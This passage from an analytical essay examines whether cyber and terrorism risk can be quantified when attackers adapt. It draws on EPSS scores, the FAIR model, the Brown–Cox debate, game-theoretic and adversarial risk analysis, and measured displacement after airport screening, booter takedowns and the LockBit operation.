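Here p₁ to pₙ are the flaw's scores at the start of each 30-day window since it was published, and the last score is reduced if its window is shorter than 30 days. One flaw in a WordPress plugin had 20 such scores, none above 0.16, and the formula gives it a 0.70 probability of past exploitation.

The formula treats each month as a new chance of attack, which may be wrong. Suppose 100 similar flaws each score 5% every month, and attackers exploit the same five throughout. After 20 months, the formula gives each flaw a 64% probability of having been exploited, although attackers have exploited only 5% of them. Mell and Spring acknowledge that errors could build up in this way, and say the margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test the formula are not public. Applied to all 273,979 flaws, the formula implies that attackers have exploited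 14.6%, more than twice the share that EPSS's sensors recorded from 2016 to 2022. Some of the gap may come from attacks the sensors missed and from inaccurate early EPSS scores. For the 66,125 flaws published since March 2023, the formula implies that attackers have exploited 1,006, or 1.5%.

### Forecasts for whole firms

Insurers cannot install sensors on every applicant's computers, but they can observe applicants' networks from the internet. In *Cloudy with a chance of breach* (2015), Liu and colleagues forecast security incidents from features of organisations that outsiders can observe. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* cites this work as evidence that incidents are predictable, but adds that models of whole organisations reveal little about which machines cause the risk. Studies that model single machines have generally reported better results, although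 the data and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Forecasts about individual firms are more useful to insurers than to the firms themselves. US insurers receive about 1.1 claims a year per 100 policies. Suppose a forecast flagged 80% of the firms that went on to claim and 15% of the others. Flagged firms would then have a claim rate of about 5.6%, compared with about 0.3% for the rest. An insurer could charge the two groups very different premiums, although about 94% of flagged firms would have no claim that year.

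Such a forecast would not show which controls prevent claims. A firm that neglects the parts of its network that outsiders can see probably neglects others too, and fixing only the visible parts might lower its score without lowering its risk. Data on which flaws attackers use give a better idea of what to fix. Allodi and Massacci, in *Security Events and Vulnerability Data for Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, cite a finding that patching about a hundred flaws found in automated attack tools would stop 40% of attempted attacks. Patching the thousands of flaws covered by a payment card industry rule, which ranks flaws by severity, would stop 4%. Both figures assume that attackers would not switch to other flaws.

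Allodi and Massacci propose estimating a company's probability of attack from its own security monitoring, and illustrate the method at a large financial firm. They limit it to untargeted attacks, which automated tools launch at anyone they reach, because these make up the vast majority of attacks. The method leaves out attackers who pick a particular victim and may react to its defences.

### What retraining can absorb

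Retraining works well against gradual change. EPSS v3 became only slightly less accurate in two years, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Jacobs and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they used training data from the last six months, one year, two years or three years. The kinds of flaws attackers prefer therefore seem to change slowly, even though the particular flaws they exploit change all the time.

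A new method of attack is harder to forecast, because a model can learn about it only after someone has detected it. Most of the sensors behind V3 recognised attacks by known signatures, so they did not record attacks that had none. EPSS cannot score a flaw until someone publishes it. LEFSA's forecasts were much worse than usual in one week, and its designers suspect a temporary change in attackers' behaviour, in the clients' systems or in Mnemonic's own procedures. Retraining after such a week could improve only later forecasts.

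Budgets and insurance premiums still need a figure for the whole year. LEFSA's 12 weeks of data cover too short a period to test one. An analyst could chain monthly EPSS scores together, but next year's scores will depend on flaws and attack tools that do not exist yet, and on the model itself. On the day V5 of the model was due for release, one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, probably because of the new version. If each score stayed constant for 12 months, the estimated chance of exploitation over the year would rise from about 0.5% to 8% without any change in what attackers did.

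EPSS scores are public, so attackers can read them too. Jacobs and colleagues note that if defenders leave low-scoring flaws unpatched, attackers might start to use them, or might plant misleading data on sites such as GitHub that feed the model. In 2023 they knew of no evidence that either had happened. Retraining would correct for a move to low-scoring flaws once the sensors recorded it. LEFSA's inputs are private, so attackers would find it harder to work out which data the model uses. But if an intruder avoids detection, that machine-week counts as free of incidents in the training data, and each retraining would then make similar machines look safer.

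## The argument that adaptive attackers have no stable frequency

Retraining corrects a forecast after attackers have changed their behaviour. A company deciding whether to buy a safeguard needs to know beforehand how attackers will respond to it, but its records show only how they behaved towards the old defences. Risk analysts developed this objection most fully in a dispute about terrorism risk, which the US government was estimating by multiplying three factors, much as FAIR does.

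### The dispute over terrorism risk

The Department of Homeland Security based many of its analyses on the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. These correspond to threat event frequency, susceptibility and the size of the loss in FAIR, except that FAIR uses a yearly rate for the first instead of a probability.

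In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security applied the same kind of reasoning to bioterrorism. Its analysts built an event tree, a diagram in which each step of an attack, such as choosing a target or a germ, has its own probability. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee objected that the tree treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much harm the attack would do. It advised the Department not to base decisions on the assessment until the faults were corrected.

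The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a second committee, examined the Department's other methods. The committee approved of using the formula for floods and earthquakes, for which analysts have long records and tested physical models. For terrorism, it considered the three factors a sensible way to organise information, but their product "not an adequate calculation tool". Terrorists, unlike rivers, may look for another target when one is better defended. The committee accepted that analysts could in principle estimate how the factors depend on one another and still multiply them. It was more worried about feedback, in which one side's choices alter the other's.

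The National Research Council also recalled a 1976 warning from Norman Rasmussen, who had led a study of reactor accidents. The study assumed that failures were basically random, which he said was surely not valid for deliberate human action. The committee recommended that the Department consider replacing fixed probabilities with game theory or with probabilities that change as analysts observe attackers. For some of its grants, the Department had halved the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10, which made the grants less sensitive to a bad estimate of threat but did not improve the estimate.

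Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already questioned whether the formula could guide spending, partly because correlations between its factors can reverse its rankings. Suppose a company's payroll portal 1 faces an average of 10 attempts a year with an average susceptibility of 2%, so the formula gives 0.2 losses a year. Portal 2 faces 10 attempts with a susceptibility of 2.5%, which gives 0.25, so it appears to need the money more. But portal 1's defences lapse for half of the year, and criminals notice. During the lapse, attempts arrive at a yearly rate of 18 and 3.6% succeed. For the rest of the year the figures are 2 and 0.4%. Portal 1 therefore has 0.328 losses a year, more than portal 2, even though both of its averages are correct. FAIR assumes that its factors are independent, which excludes cases like this.

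### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even unbiased and well-calibrated experts can mislead, because the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows.

In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed, so he chooses the middle one. The attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The experts would then be right, but only because he followed their ranking, and he would have followed a random ranking in the same way.

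Keeping the analysis secret prevents this but leaves another problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, and wants only to succeed. Either would kill a million people. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which reduces the deaths it causes to 100,000, or partly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst who asks which attack is more attractive will conclude that the attacker is certain to choose B and recommend protecting heavily against it.

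But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance he learns that it would and uses it, and a 40% chance he learns that it would fail and tries A instead. The probability of attack A has risen from 0 to 0.4, although the defender knows nothing new. If the attacker can test both plans and prefers A when both would work, he chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.42, and otherwise does not attack. Their assumptions lead to the following expected deaths.

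| Defence | Attacker cannot test | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Partial protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

When the defender does not know what the attacker can test, Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, the one with the smallest loss in the worst case. In this example, she should protect partly against both. This leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker cannot test anything.

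They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because that is the only case in which he might not attack. This is true of the number of attacks but not of the deaths. An attacker who has tested both plans never fails, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he can't test either.

Another of their examples concerns susceptibility. The defender has records of about 2,000 attacks but does not know that two groups carried them out.

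| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B, and A has the better overall record only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the last row will strengthen the defences against A. If that pushes both groups towards B, their success rates will roughly double. The numbers are invented, but a company that calculates susceptibility as the fraction of attempts that caused a loss has the same problem, because its 2% partly reflects which criminals chose to try.

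### The case for estimating anyway

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who defend the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Ezell and colleagues regard a probability as a measure of what the analyst believes, given what she knows. She estimates the probability of an attack based on the present defences and the terrorists' known motives and abilities, and estimates it again when the defences change. They see no fundamental difference between this and a judgement about a storm or a machine.

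Ezell and colleagues add that officials already make judgements about attackers, often in words that hide disagreement. In 1951 US intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that issued the estimate, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, while the State Department had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other authors what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. Numbers would have revealed the disagreement before the board issued the estimate.

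But they also concede that a new estimate made after defences change is not always the best one, because analysts can rarely tell whether terrorists have noticed the change. They suggest showing officials the old and new estimates side by side. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have.

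Probability can still handle a good part of this problem. In the example with attacks A and B, the defender does not know whether the attacker can test B, but she can estimate the chance that he can. If he cannot, heavy protection against B saves 60,000 more lives than partial protection against both. If he can, it saves 36,000 fewer. Partial protection is therefore better on average if she puts the chance that he can test B above 62.5%. This reasoning uses only ordinary probabilities, but it applies them to what the attacker may learn, which the three-factor formula has no term for.

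Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker will learn, and recommend doing so. The objection therefore holds only against a probability of attack that the analyst fixes before considering defences, not against probability in general. It is still disputed whether anyone can judge the 62.5% well enough. Brown and Cox doubt it, citing Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts, which they read as showing that experts do slightly worse than random guesses.

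### The objection in computer security

Donn Parker, who had studied computer crime since the 1970s, argued in the 2000s that companies should stop basing security on risk assessment. He thought that nobody can estimate how often unknown people with unknown skills and motives will attack, and that the frequency and impact of attacks depend on each other in ways the defender cannot know. He advised companies to follow the practice of other well-run organisations and to comply with the law.

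Vilhelm Verendel made a more limited claim in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, a 2009 survey of work from 1981 to 2008. He found that researchers had rarely tested their methods on data from real operations and had taken many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that they hold for security. Good tests could answer this criticism, but Parker's argument would stand however much data companies collected.

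*Quantifying CyberRisk*, by the security company LevelBlue, illustrates the objection with a gas well. If a valve fails once in two million uses, engineers can calculate the risk and add a backup. There is no such figure for a competitor or an angry employee who might sabotage the well, and saboteurs can change their methods in response to protection. Their motives can also change for reasons unrelated to security. A film studio's controls may have been adequate against its usual enemies until it made a film mocking a foreign leader and attracted a skilled state attacker.

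LevelBlue blames methods that treat a probability as the result of repeated trials, and recommends Bayesian methods, in which analysts revise a belief as they learn more. These would have helped the studio only if someone there had thought of the film as a security matter. The studio could then have estimated the chance of an attack if it released the film, though the estimate would have been very uncertain.

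### Dependence between FAIR's factors

In FAIR, the probability of action depends partly on the effort the attacker expects, so a control that lowers susceptibility can also make him less likely to act. If he has another way in, the control can make him more likely to use it. An analyst who changes only the susceptibility estimate assumes that attackers won't react.

Suppose the payroll company's ten attempts a year all come through path A, where 2% succeed. Each loss costs $500,000, so the company's expected loss is $100,000 a year. The company is considering the control from the earlier example, which costs $30,000 a year and would cut susceptibility on path A to 1%. Criminals could also use path B, where 1.5% of attempts would succeed, but they have not done so because path A was better for them.

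| Response to the control | Losses per year | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| All ten attempts stay on path A | 0.10 | $50,000 |
| All ten move to path B | 0.15 | $25,000 |
| Five move to path B, five stop | 0.075 | $62,500 |
| All ten stop | 0 | $100,000 |

Assuming a fixed attack rate gives the first row, where the control appears worth buying. If every criminal switches to path B, the company will spend $30,000 a year to save $25,000. The control breaks even when 80% switch and the rest stay on path A. A separate analysis of path B would not have warned the company, because its logs contained no attempts on that path and would have produced an estimate of zero.

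The error can also go the other way, as the last two rows show. *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net trade article about banks that use FAIR, quotes a risk manager who sees evidence that a large bank with inadequate defences is attacked less if criminals think it is strong. He points to payment frauds that had concentrated on banks in emerging markets. Such a reputation lowers the probability of action without changing susceptibility.

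Kovrr, which sells cyber risk models, concedes in *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026) that adaptation is "a genuine structural weakness" and advises customers to read the projected benefit of a single control as an upper limit. That advice is sensible when attackers have other ways into the same company, but wrong if the control makes them give up or go elsewhere.

Kovrr also maintains that models remain useful for comparing options, because a model that is wrong by a constant factor still ranks them correctly. But the error caused by adaptation is not constant, so it can change the ranking. Suppose a second control, at the same price, would cut susceptibility by 35% on both paths, to 1.3% on A and 0.975% on B. Criminals would have no reason to leave path A, and losses would fall to 0.13. A model that assumes a fixed attack rate would rank the first control higher, because it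 should reduce losses to 0.10. If criminals switch paths, the first control reduces losses only to 0.15, and the second is better. Kovrr says that controls which raise attackers' costs on many paths hold up better, so its customers would need to include that judgement in the comparison.

Some attackers hardly react to what any one company does. Criminals who scan the whole internet with automated tools may not notice that one target has become harder to attack, so a fixed attack rate is a fair approximation for them until many companies make the same change. How many attackers switch in practice has to be measured.

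### The FAIR Institute's reply

The FAIR Institute's *Intelligent Adversaries* defends quantification against this argument. It argues that adaptation by attackers undermines qualitative ratings such as high, medium and low as much as it undermines numbers, and that an analyst who is unsure how often attackers will strike can use a wider range. It also argues that organisations should update their analyses periodically because attackers change, and that doing so is no harder with numbers than with ratings.

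The comparison with ratings is correct, as calling a risk "high" does not make an attacker more predictable. It is a good answer to anyone who would replace FAIR with a coloured chart, but it does not address Brown and Cox's proposal to replace fixed probabilities with models of the attacker's choices. The FAIR Institute also criticises companies that follow best practice slavishly, because this gives attackers a clear picture of the defences. That is a fair warning about Parker's alternative, but in giving it the Institute accepts the objection's premise that attackers respond to the defender's method.

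Wider ranges can account for uncertainty about the attack rate, but they don't correct the estimated effect of a control. If the company widened its estimate of attempts on path A from between 2 and 26 a year to between 1 and 100, halving susceptibility would still halve the expected losses in every run of the simulation, because the same number of attempts enters the calculations with and without the control. But if all the criminals switch to path B, the control reduces losses by only a quarter. A wider range can't produce that result unless the analyst also lets the number of attempts depend on the control.

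Updating the estimate works best if the company tracks attempts, because losses are too rare to show whether the true figure is 0.10 or 0.15 a year. If all ten attempts a year moved from path A to path B, the company could see the change in its logs within months, provided it monitored both paths. By then it would have paid for the control, but it could still cancel the control or strengthen path B. Frequent updates are much less useful against a patient attacker who strikes once, or one who leaves no trace until he succeeds.

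### Deriving the attack rate from choices

Game-theoretic models derive how often attacks should happen from what each side wants. The simplest case is the inspection game. Suppose an employee could steal through the payroll system on any given day, and the company can inspect that day's payments. An inspection costs the company 1 unit and prevents the theft, while an uninspected theft costs it 20.

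Neither side can settle on a fixed habit. If the company always inspected, the employee would never steal, and the company would be wasting its money. If it stopped inspecting, she would steal every day, and it would start again. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to be unpredictable. The company is willing to vary its behaviour only if inspecting and not inspecting cost it the same on average. When the probability of theft is q, this requires

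20 × q = 1, so q = 1/20 = 5%

The company's own costs determine the probability of theft. If inspections became half as expensive, it would fall to 2.5%.

The employee's gains and losses determine how often the company inspects. Suppose she gains 4 from a successful theft and loses 16 if the company catches her. She is indifferent when the company inspects with probability p, where

4 × (1 − p) = 16 × p, so p = 20%

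If the company raises the penalty to 36, it can inspect less often, and p falls to 10%. The probability of theft remains 5%, but fewer thefts are caught, so successful thefts rise from 4% of days to 4.5%. An analyst who lowered the probability of action because of the heavier penalty would have been wrong.

An adaptive attacker can therefore have a stable frequency. Years of records from this company would look like random thefts at a constant 5% rate, and a Poisson process would fit them well. But the rate would change if the company changed its inspection policy. If the company announced that it would inspect a random 25% of days and did so, thefts would stop. If it cut inspections to 15%, the employee would steal every day.

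The conclusion about penalties depends on whether the company can commit to a policy. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses her own. In the inspection game, a company that credibly announced it would inspect slightly more than 20% of the time would deter every theft at an average cost of about 0.2 a day, compared with 1 in the equilibrium. The heavier penalty would halve that cost to about 0.1.

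The two versions require different knowledge. To predict the 5%, the company needs to know only its own costs, but it has to assume that the employee knows them too and responds to them exactly. An outside criminal is unlikely to know what an inspection costs his victim. To choose the 20%, the company needs to know what the thief stands to gain and lose.

### What an attack costs the attacker

Estimates of attackers' costs could supply part of that knowledge. In his doctoral thesis, *Anticipating Adversary Cost*, Derbyshire (2022) observes that risk assessors concentrate on vulnerability and impact because they can gather reliable data about them, and often speculate about the threat. He studied how professional attackers, whom companies hire to test their defences, worked on a practical scenario, and concluded that they weigh time, money and risk.

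Derbyshire's framework divides an attack into the steps listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The assessor estimates a range of hours and a range of costs in pounds for each step. She then corrects for work the attacker needs to do only once, adjusts for the risk he runs, and combines the steps into a cost for the whole attack. In one worked example, the attacker sends a malicious email attachment, then uses stolen login details to move to other machines. Derbyshire evaluated the framework by interviewing risk assessors, which tests whether they find it valid and useful but not whether criminals avoid the attacks it rates as expensive.

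Estimates of attackers' costs can show whether they will switch or give up. Suppose a successful attack on the payroll company is worth $50,000 to a criminal, and each attempt costs him $600 on either path. Before the control, an attempt on path A earns him 2% × $50,000 − $600, or $400 on average. After the control, he loses an average of $100 per attempt on path A. Path B still earns him $150, so he switches. If the company also made every attempt $200 more expensive, he would lose $50 per attempt on path B and would stop. The company's expected number of losses would then be zero instead of 0.15 a year.

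This calculation requires the value of what the attacker would gain as well as the cost of the attempt. Derbyshire's framework estimates only the cost, and no company knows exactly what its data are worth to a thief.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced in 2009, lets the defender be uncertain about the attacker's aims. She makes her own decision by weighing expected losses, as in FAIR, but derives the probability of each attack from a model of the attacker's decision. For each defence d and each possible attack a, she needs

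P(a | d) = the probability that a is the attacker's best choice when he faces d

To estimate P(a | d), the probability that the attacker chooses action a against defence d, the defender describes her beliefs about his gains, costs and chances of success as probability distributions. A computer draws one attacker at random from these distributions, works out what he would do against d, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose a is the estimate. The defender does this for every defence she is considering and selects the one with the lowest expected loss, including its price.

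Ezell and colleagues had listed this arrangement among the possible ways to model terrorists. It treats the defender's choices as decisions and the attacker's as uncertain events that those decisions influence. Unlike the equilibrium of the inspection game, it doesn't require each side to know the other's costs. It also produces, before the defence is in place, the conditional estimate that Ezell and colleagues asked for.

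Suppose the payroll company's attackers know the chance of success on each path and pay $600 per attempt. The company thinks the prize is worth between $20,000 and $100,000 to them, with all values equally likely. Before the control, path A is profitable if the prize exceeds $30,000, which is true for 87.5% of the simulated criminals. The company sees ten attempts a year, so about 11.4 criminals a year must be considering one. After the control, path B is the better choice, but it is profitable only if the prize exceeds $40,000, which is true for 75%. That leaves 8.6 attempts a year, all on path B, and 0.129 losses a year. The table repeats the calculation for two other beliefs about the prize, each of which also gives ten attempts before the control.

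| Believed value of the prize | Attempts after the control | Losses per year | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $100,000 | 8.6 | 0.129 | $35,700 |
| $35,000 to $100,000 | 9.2 | 0.138 | $30,800 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 10 | 0.150 | $25,000 |

The control costs $30,000, so it is worth buying under the first two beliefs and not under the third. The company's records fit all three equally well, since each implies the ten attempts the company has seen. With this method, the company makes an explicit guess about what attackers want instead of assuming they won't react. That is an improvement, because others can challenge the guess and the company can see how much depends on it, but past attack counts alone cannot confirm the guess.

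*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2021), by Ríos Insua and other colleagues, extends the method to computer security. It covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks and treats insurance as one of the defender's options. Its case study is simplified, and a real company would have to describe the aims, costs and beliefs of every group that might attack it. This is easiest for criminals who want money, because ransom demands and the prices of stolen data indicate roughly how much they could gain. It is much harder for a government that wants secrets or an employee who wants revenge.

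A company that can't describe an attacker's aims can still prefer measures that work whatever the attacker chooses. Brown and Cox recommend spending on resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly after an attack, instead of guessing where the next one will come. If better backups reduced the cost of each loss from $500,000 to $300,000, the payroll company would save 40% on either path, and criminals would gain nothing by switching. The company would still need a loss rate to decide how much to spend on the backups, which would be worth $40,000 a year at 0.2 losses a year and $20,000 at 0.1.

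## Measured changes in attacks after defences or policing change

The payroll company's control saved money only if fewer than 80% of criminals switched to the other path. The company can't observe that share in advance, but researchers have measured similar responses where a new defence or a police operation began on a known date. They mostly use interrupted time series, which means fitting a curve to the attack counts before that date, extending it, and taking the gap between the curve and the later counts as the effect. This method accounts for steady trends and seasonal patterns, but not for other events in the same weeks or changes in the share of attacks that victims report.

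### Airport metal detectors

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In 1978 the economist William Landes found that hijackings had become far rarer since then, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies* (Enders, Sandler and Cauley, 1990) compared the detectors with three later US policies, including tougher laws and better embassy security, and found that the detectors were the most successful.

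A count of hijackings can't show whether the hijackers gave up or switched to something else. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, therefore studied several kinds of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on the recent numbers of every kind, and added terms that switch on when a policy starts. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (taking hostages in a building) increased. Enders explained the shift by comparing terrorist groups to firms, which use less of an input when its price rises.

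The data cover 15 years after the change, enough to tell a lasting shift from a temporary dip, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it. The US and Cuba, a common destination for hijackers, signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, and quarterly counts can't separate its effect from that of the detectors. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, accepts that detectors reduce hijackings and says attackers may switch to other kinds of attack. It also reports that the field has almost no high-quality evaluations.

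The harm per attack can change as well. After governments protected their facilities, terrorists turned to attacking people. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that there may have been fewer incidents but greater harm to people. If so, an analyst who lowered the attack frequency but kept the old estimate of harm per attack would have underestimated the remaining risk.

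### Displacement of ordinary crime

Criminologists have many more cases. In a 2009 review, Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, lighting or cameras that make a crime harder in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to crime elsewhere. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and in 27% the benefit spread to places or targets the project had not protected, perhaps because criminals did not know where the protection ended. When crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction from the project.

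The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it does not mean that a quarter of burglars went to another street. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each observation was consistent with displacement, and the results are only a general guide to its probability. Evaluators also find displacement only where they look for it, so they would usually miss a burglar who took up shoplifting in another town.

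Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reviewed police operations concentrated on small areas and came to a similar view, that displacement is "far from inevitable". They could not test some findings statistically, and 3ie, which appraises such reviews, rates its confidence in this one as low.

These results transfer poorly to computer crime, because a criminal who scans the internet can switch to another company with almost no effort and doesn't lose local knowledge as a burglar does when leaving a familiar neighbourhood.

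Payment cards are a common example of crime moving online. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, but it protects a purchase only when a terminal reads it, and thieves can still use stolen card numbers on websites. The size of the shift is hard to measure because banks introduced chips while online shopping was growing. If online sales doubled and the share lost to fraud stayed the same, online fraud would double even if no thief changed methods. A convincing estimate would need a comparison, such as between countries that introduced chips in different years.

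### Police action against sellers of denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell such attacks for $10 to $20 a month. Tens of thousands of attacks happen every week, so researchers can measure the effect of a police operation within weeks. Many attacks bounce traffic off badly configured servers, and researchers count these attacks by running decoys that attackers mistake for such servers.

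Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, modelled the weekly count from June 2016 to April 2019 with a negative binomial regression:

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + b × (1 during the intervention, otherwise 0)

An intervention therefore multiplies the expected count by e^b. For an FBI operation in December 2018, b was −0.393, and e^(−0.393) is about 0.675, or 32% fewer attacks. Five periods stood out:

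| Event | Date | Change in weekly attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its market for booters | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, with arrests | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of Mirai, a program used in large attacks | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
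| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, with three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues chose these periods by finding weeks when attacks fell well below their model's predictions, then matched them to known events. There were about a dozen publicised events in under three years, so a chance dip would often have fallen near one. The October 2018 row, which shows the largest drop, looks doubtful for this reason. That drop followed a sentence of home confinement and community service for a man who had helped investigators, and Collier and colleagues find no consistent effect of court cases.

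Differences between countries are better evidence that the police caused some of the drops. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on US targets fell by 24%, while the fall in Russia was too small to distinguish from chance. In the Netherlands, attacks rose by 146% for four weeks, presumably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

The study's best comparison concerns advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning young people in Britain that such attacks are illegal. The slope of the UK's upward trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the slope in the US, where nobody saw the adverts, rose from 5.3 to 6.8. A worldwide change in booters would have affected both countries. The UK count stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts stopped, and then began to grow again.

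*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the December 2018 operation using traffic records from a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter was soon back under a new domain name. The decoy counts may overstate how long the effect lasted. From March 2019, the attack totals that booters publish on their own sites were rising again while the decoy count stayed flat. Collier and colleagues think booters were moving to attacks sent directly from hijacked computers, which decoys do not detect.

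Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those in operation. They seized 13 more domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the first group of booters returned, typically within a day. Visits to the new sites stayed 80% to 90% below the old level. Attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks.

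The first seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often fall anyway, so Vu and colleagues also estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. Their model's coefficients convert to these percentages:

| Source of the count | December 2022, with seizures | December 2021, without |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
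| NETSCOUT, a security company (attacks of the type booters favour) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four sources, the drop was about as large without the seizures, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit. The May 2023 seizures, which were not near a holiday, had no measurable effect in any source.

Some customers give up when they lose a way to pay. Collier and colleagues cite a study of the booter service vDOS, whose customers could no longer use PayPal after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Only 11% of those who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

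### The operation against LockBit

LockBit rented its ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and gave the group 20% of each ransom. The security company Trend Micro attributes 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. In February 2024, Europol, Eurojust and agencies from 12 countries took over its servers (*Inside LockBit*, 2025). LockBit was back online at a new address within days, but its income was 79% lower in the second half of the year, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments (TechRepublic, *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*).

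The effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to judge. The table combines worldwide figures from Chainalysis with reports from US financial institutions, taken from *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

| Year | US incidents | US payments | Worldwide payments, first count | Worldwide payments, later count | Share of victims who paid |
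|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,403 | | | | |
| 2022 | 1,206 | | | | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $813 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | | | $820 million | | 28.8% |

Worldwide ransomware payments fell by 26% in 2024 if Chainalysis's first counts for 2023 and 2024 are compared, and by 29% if its revised counts are. The 35% fall given in news reports compares the first count for 2024 with the revised count for 2023. Chainalysis revises its totals because it keeps finding payments after the year ends. It raised its total for 2022 by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the revised figure for 2024. The 8% decline reported for 2025 also compares a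 first count with a revised one. The first count for 2025 was slightly higher than the first count for 2024.

The fall in payments also came too late to fit the operation well. Payments were on course for a record in the first half of 2024, which included the four months after the seizure, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions*. They fell after July. CyberScoop reports that Chainalysis compares this fall to the declines in the second half of each year since 2021, though this one was steeper. US incidents had also fallen by 14% in 2022, two years before the operation, and then risen by 25%.

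In FinCEN's data, total payments fell by a third in 2024 while incidents fell by 2%. The average payment per incident dropped from about $730,000 to $500,000, but the median dropped by only 11%, so most of the change came from very large ransoms. This would make sense if LockBit and ALPHV, a group that US police had disrupted in December 2023, had been unusually good at extracting such ransoms. Together they had received more than a quarter of the payments in the data. In FAIR's terms, the police operations may have reduced the size of losses much more than their frequency.

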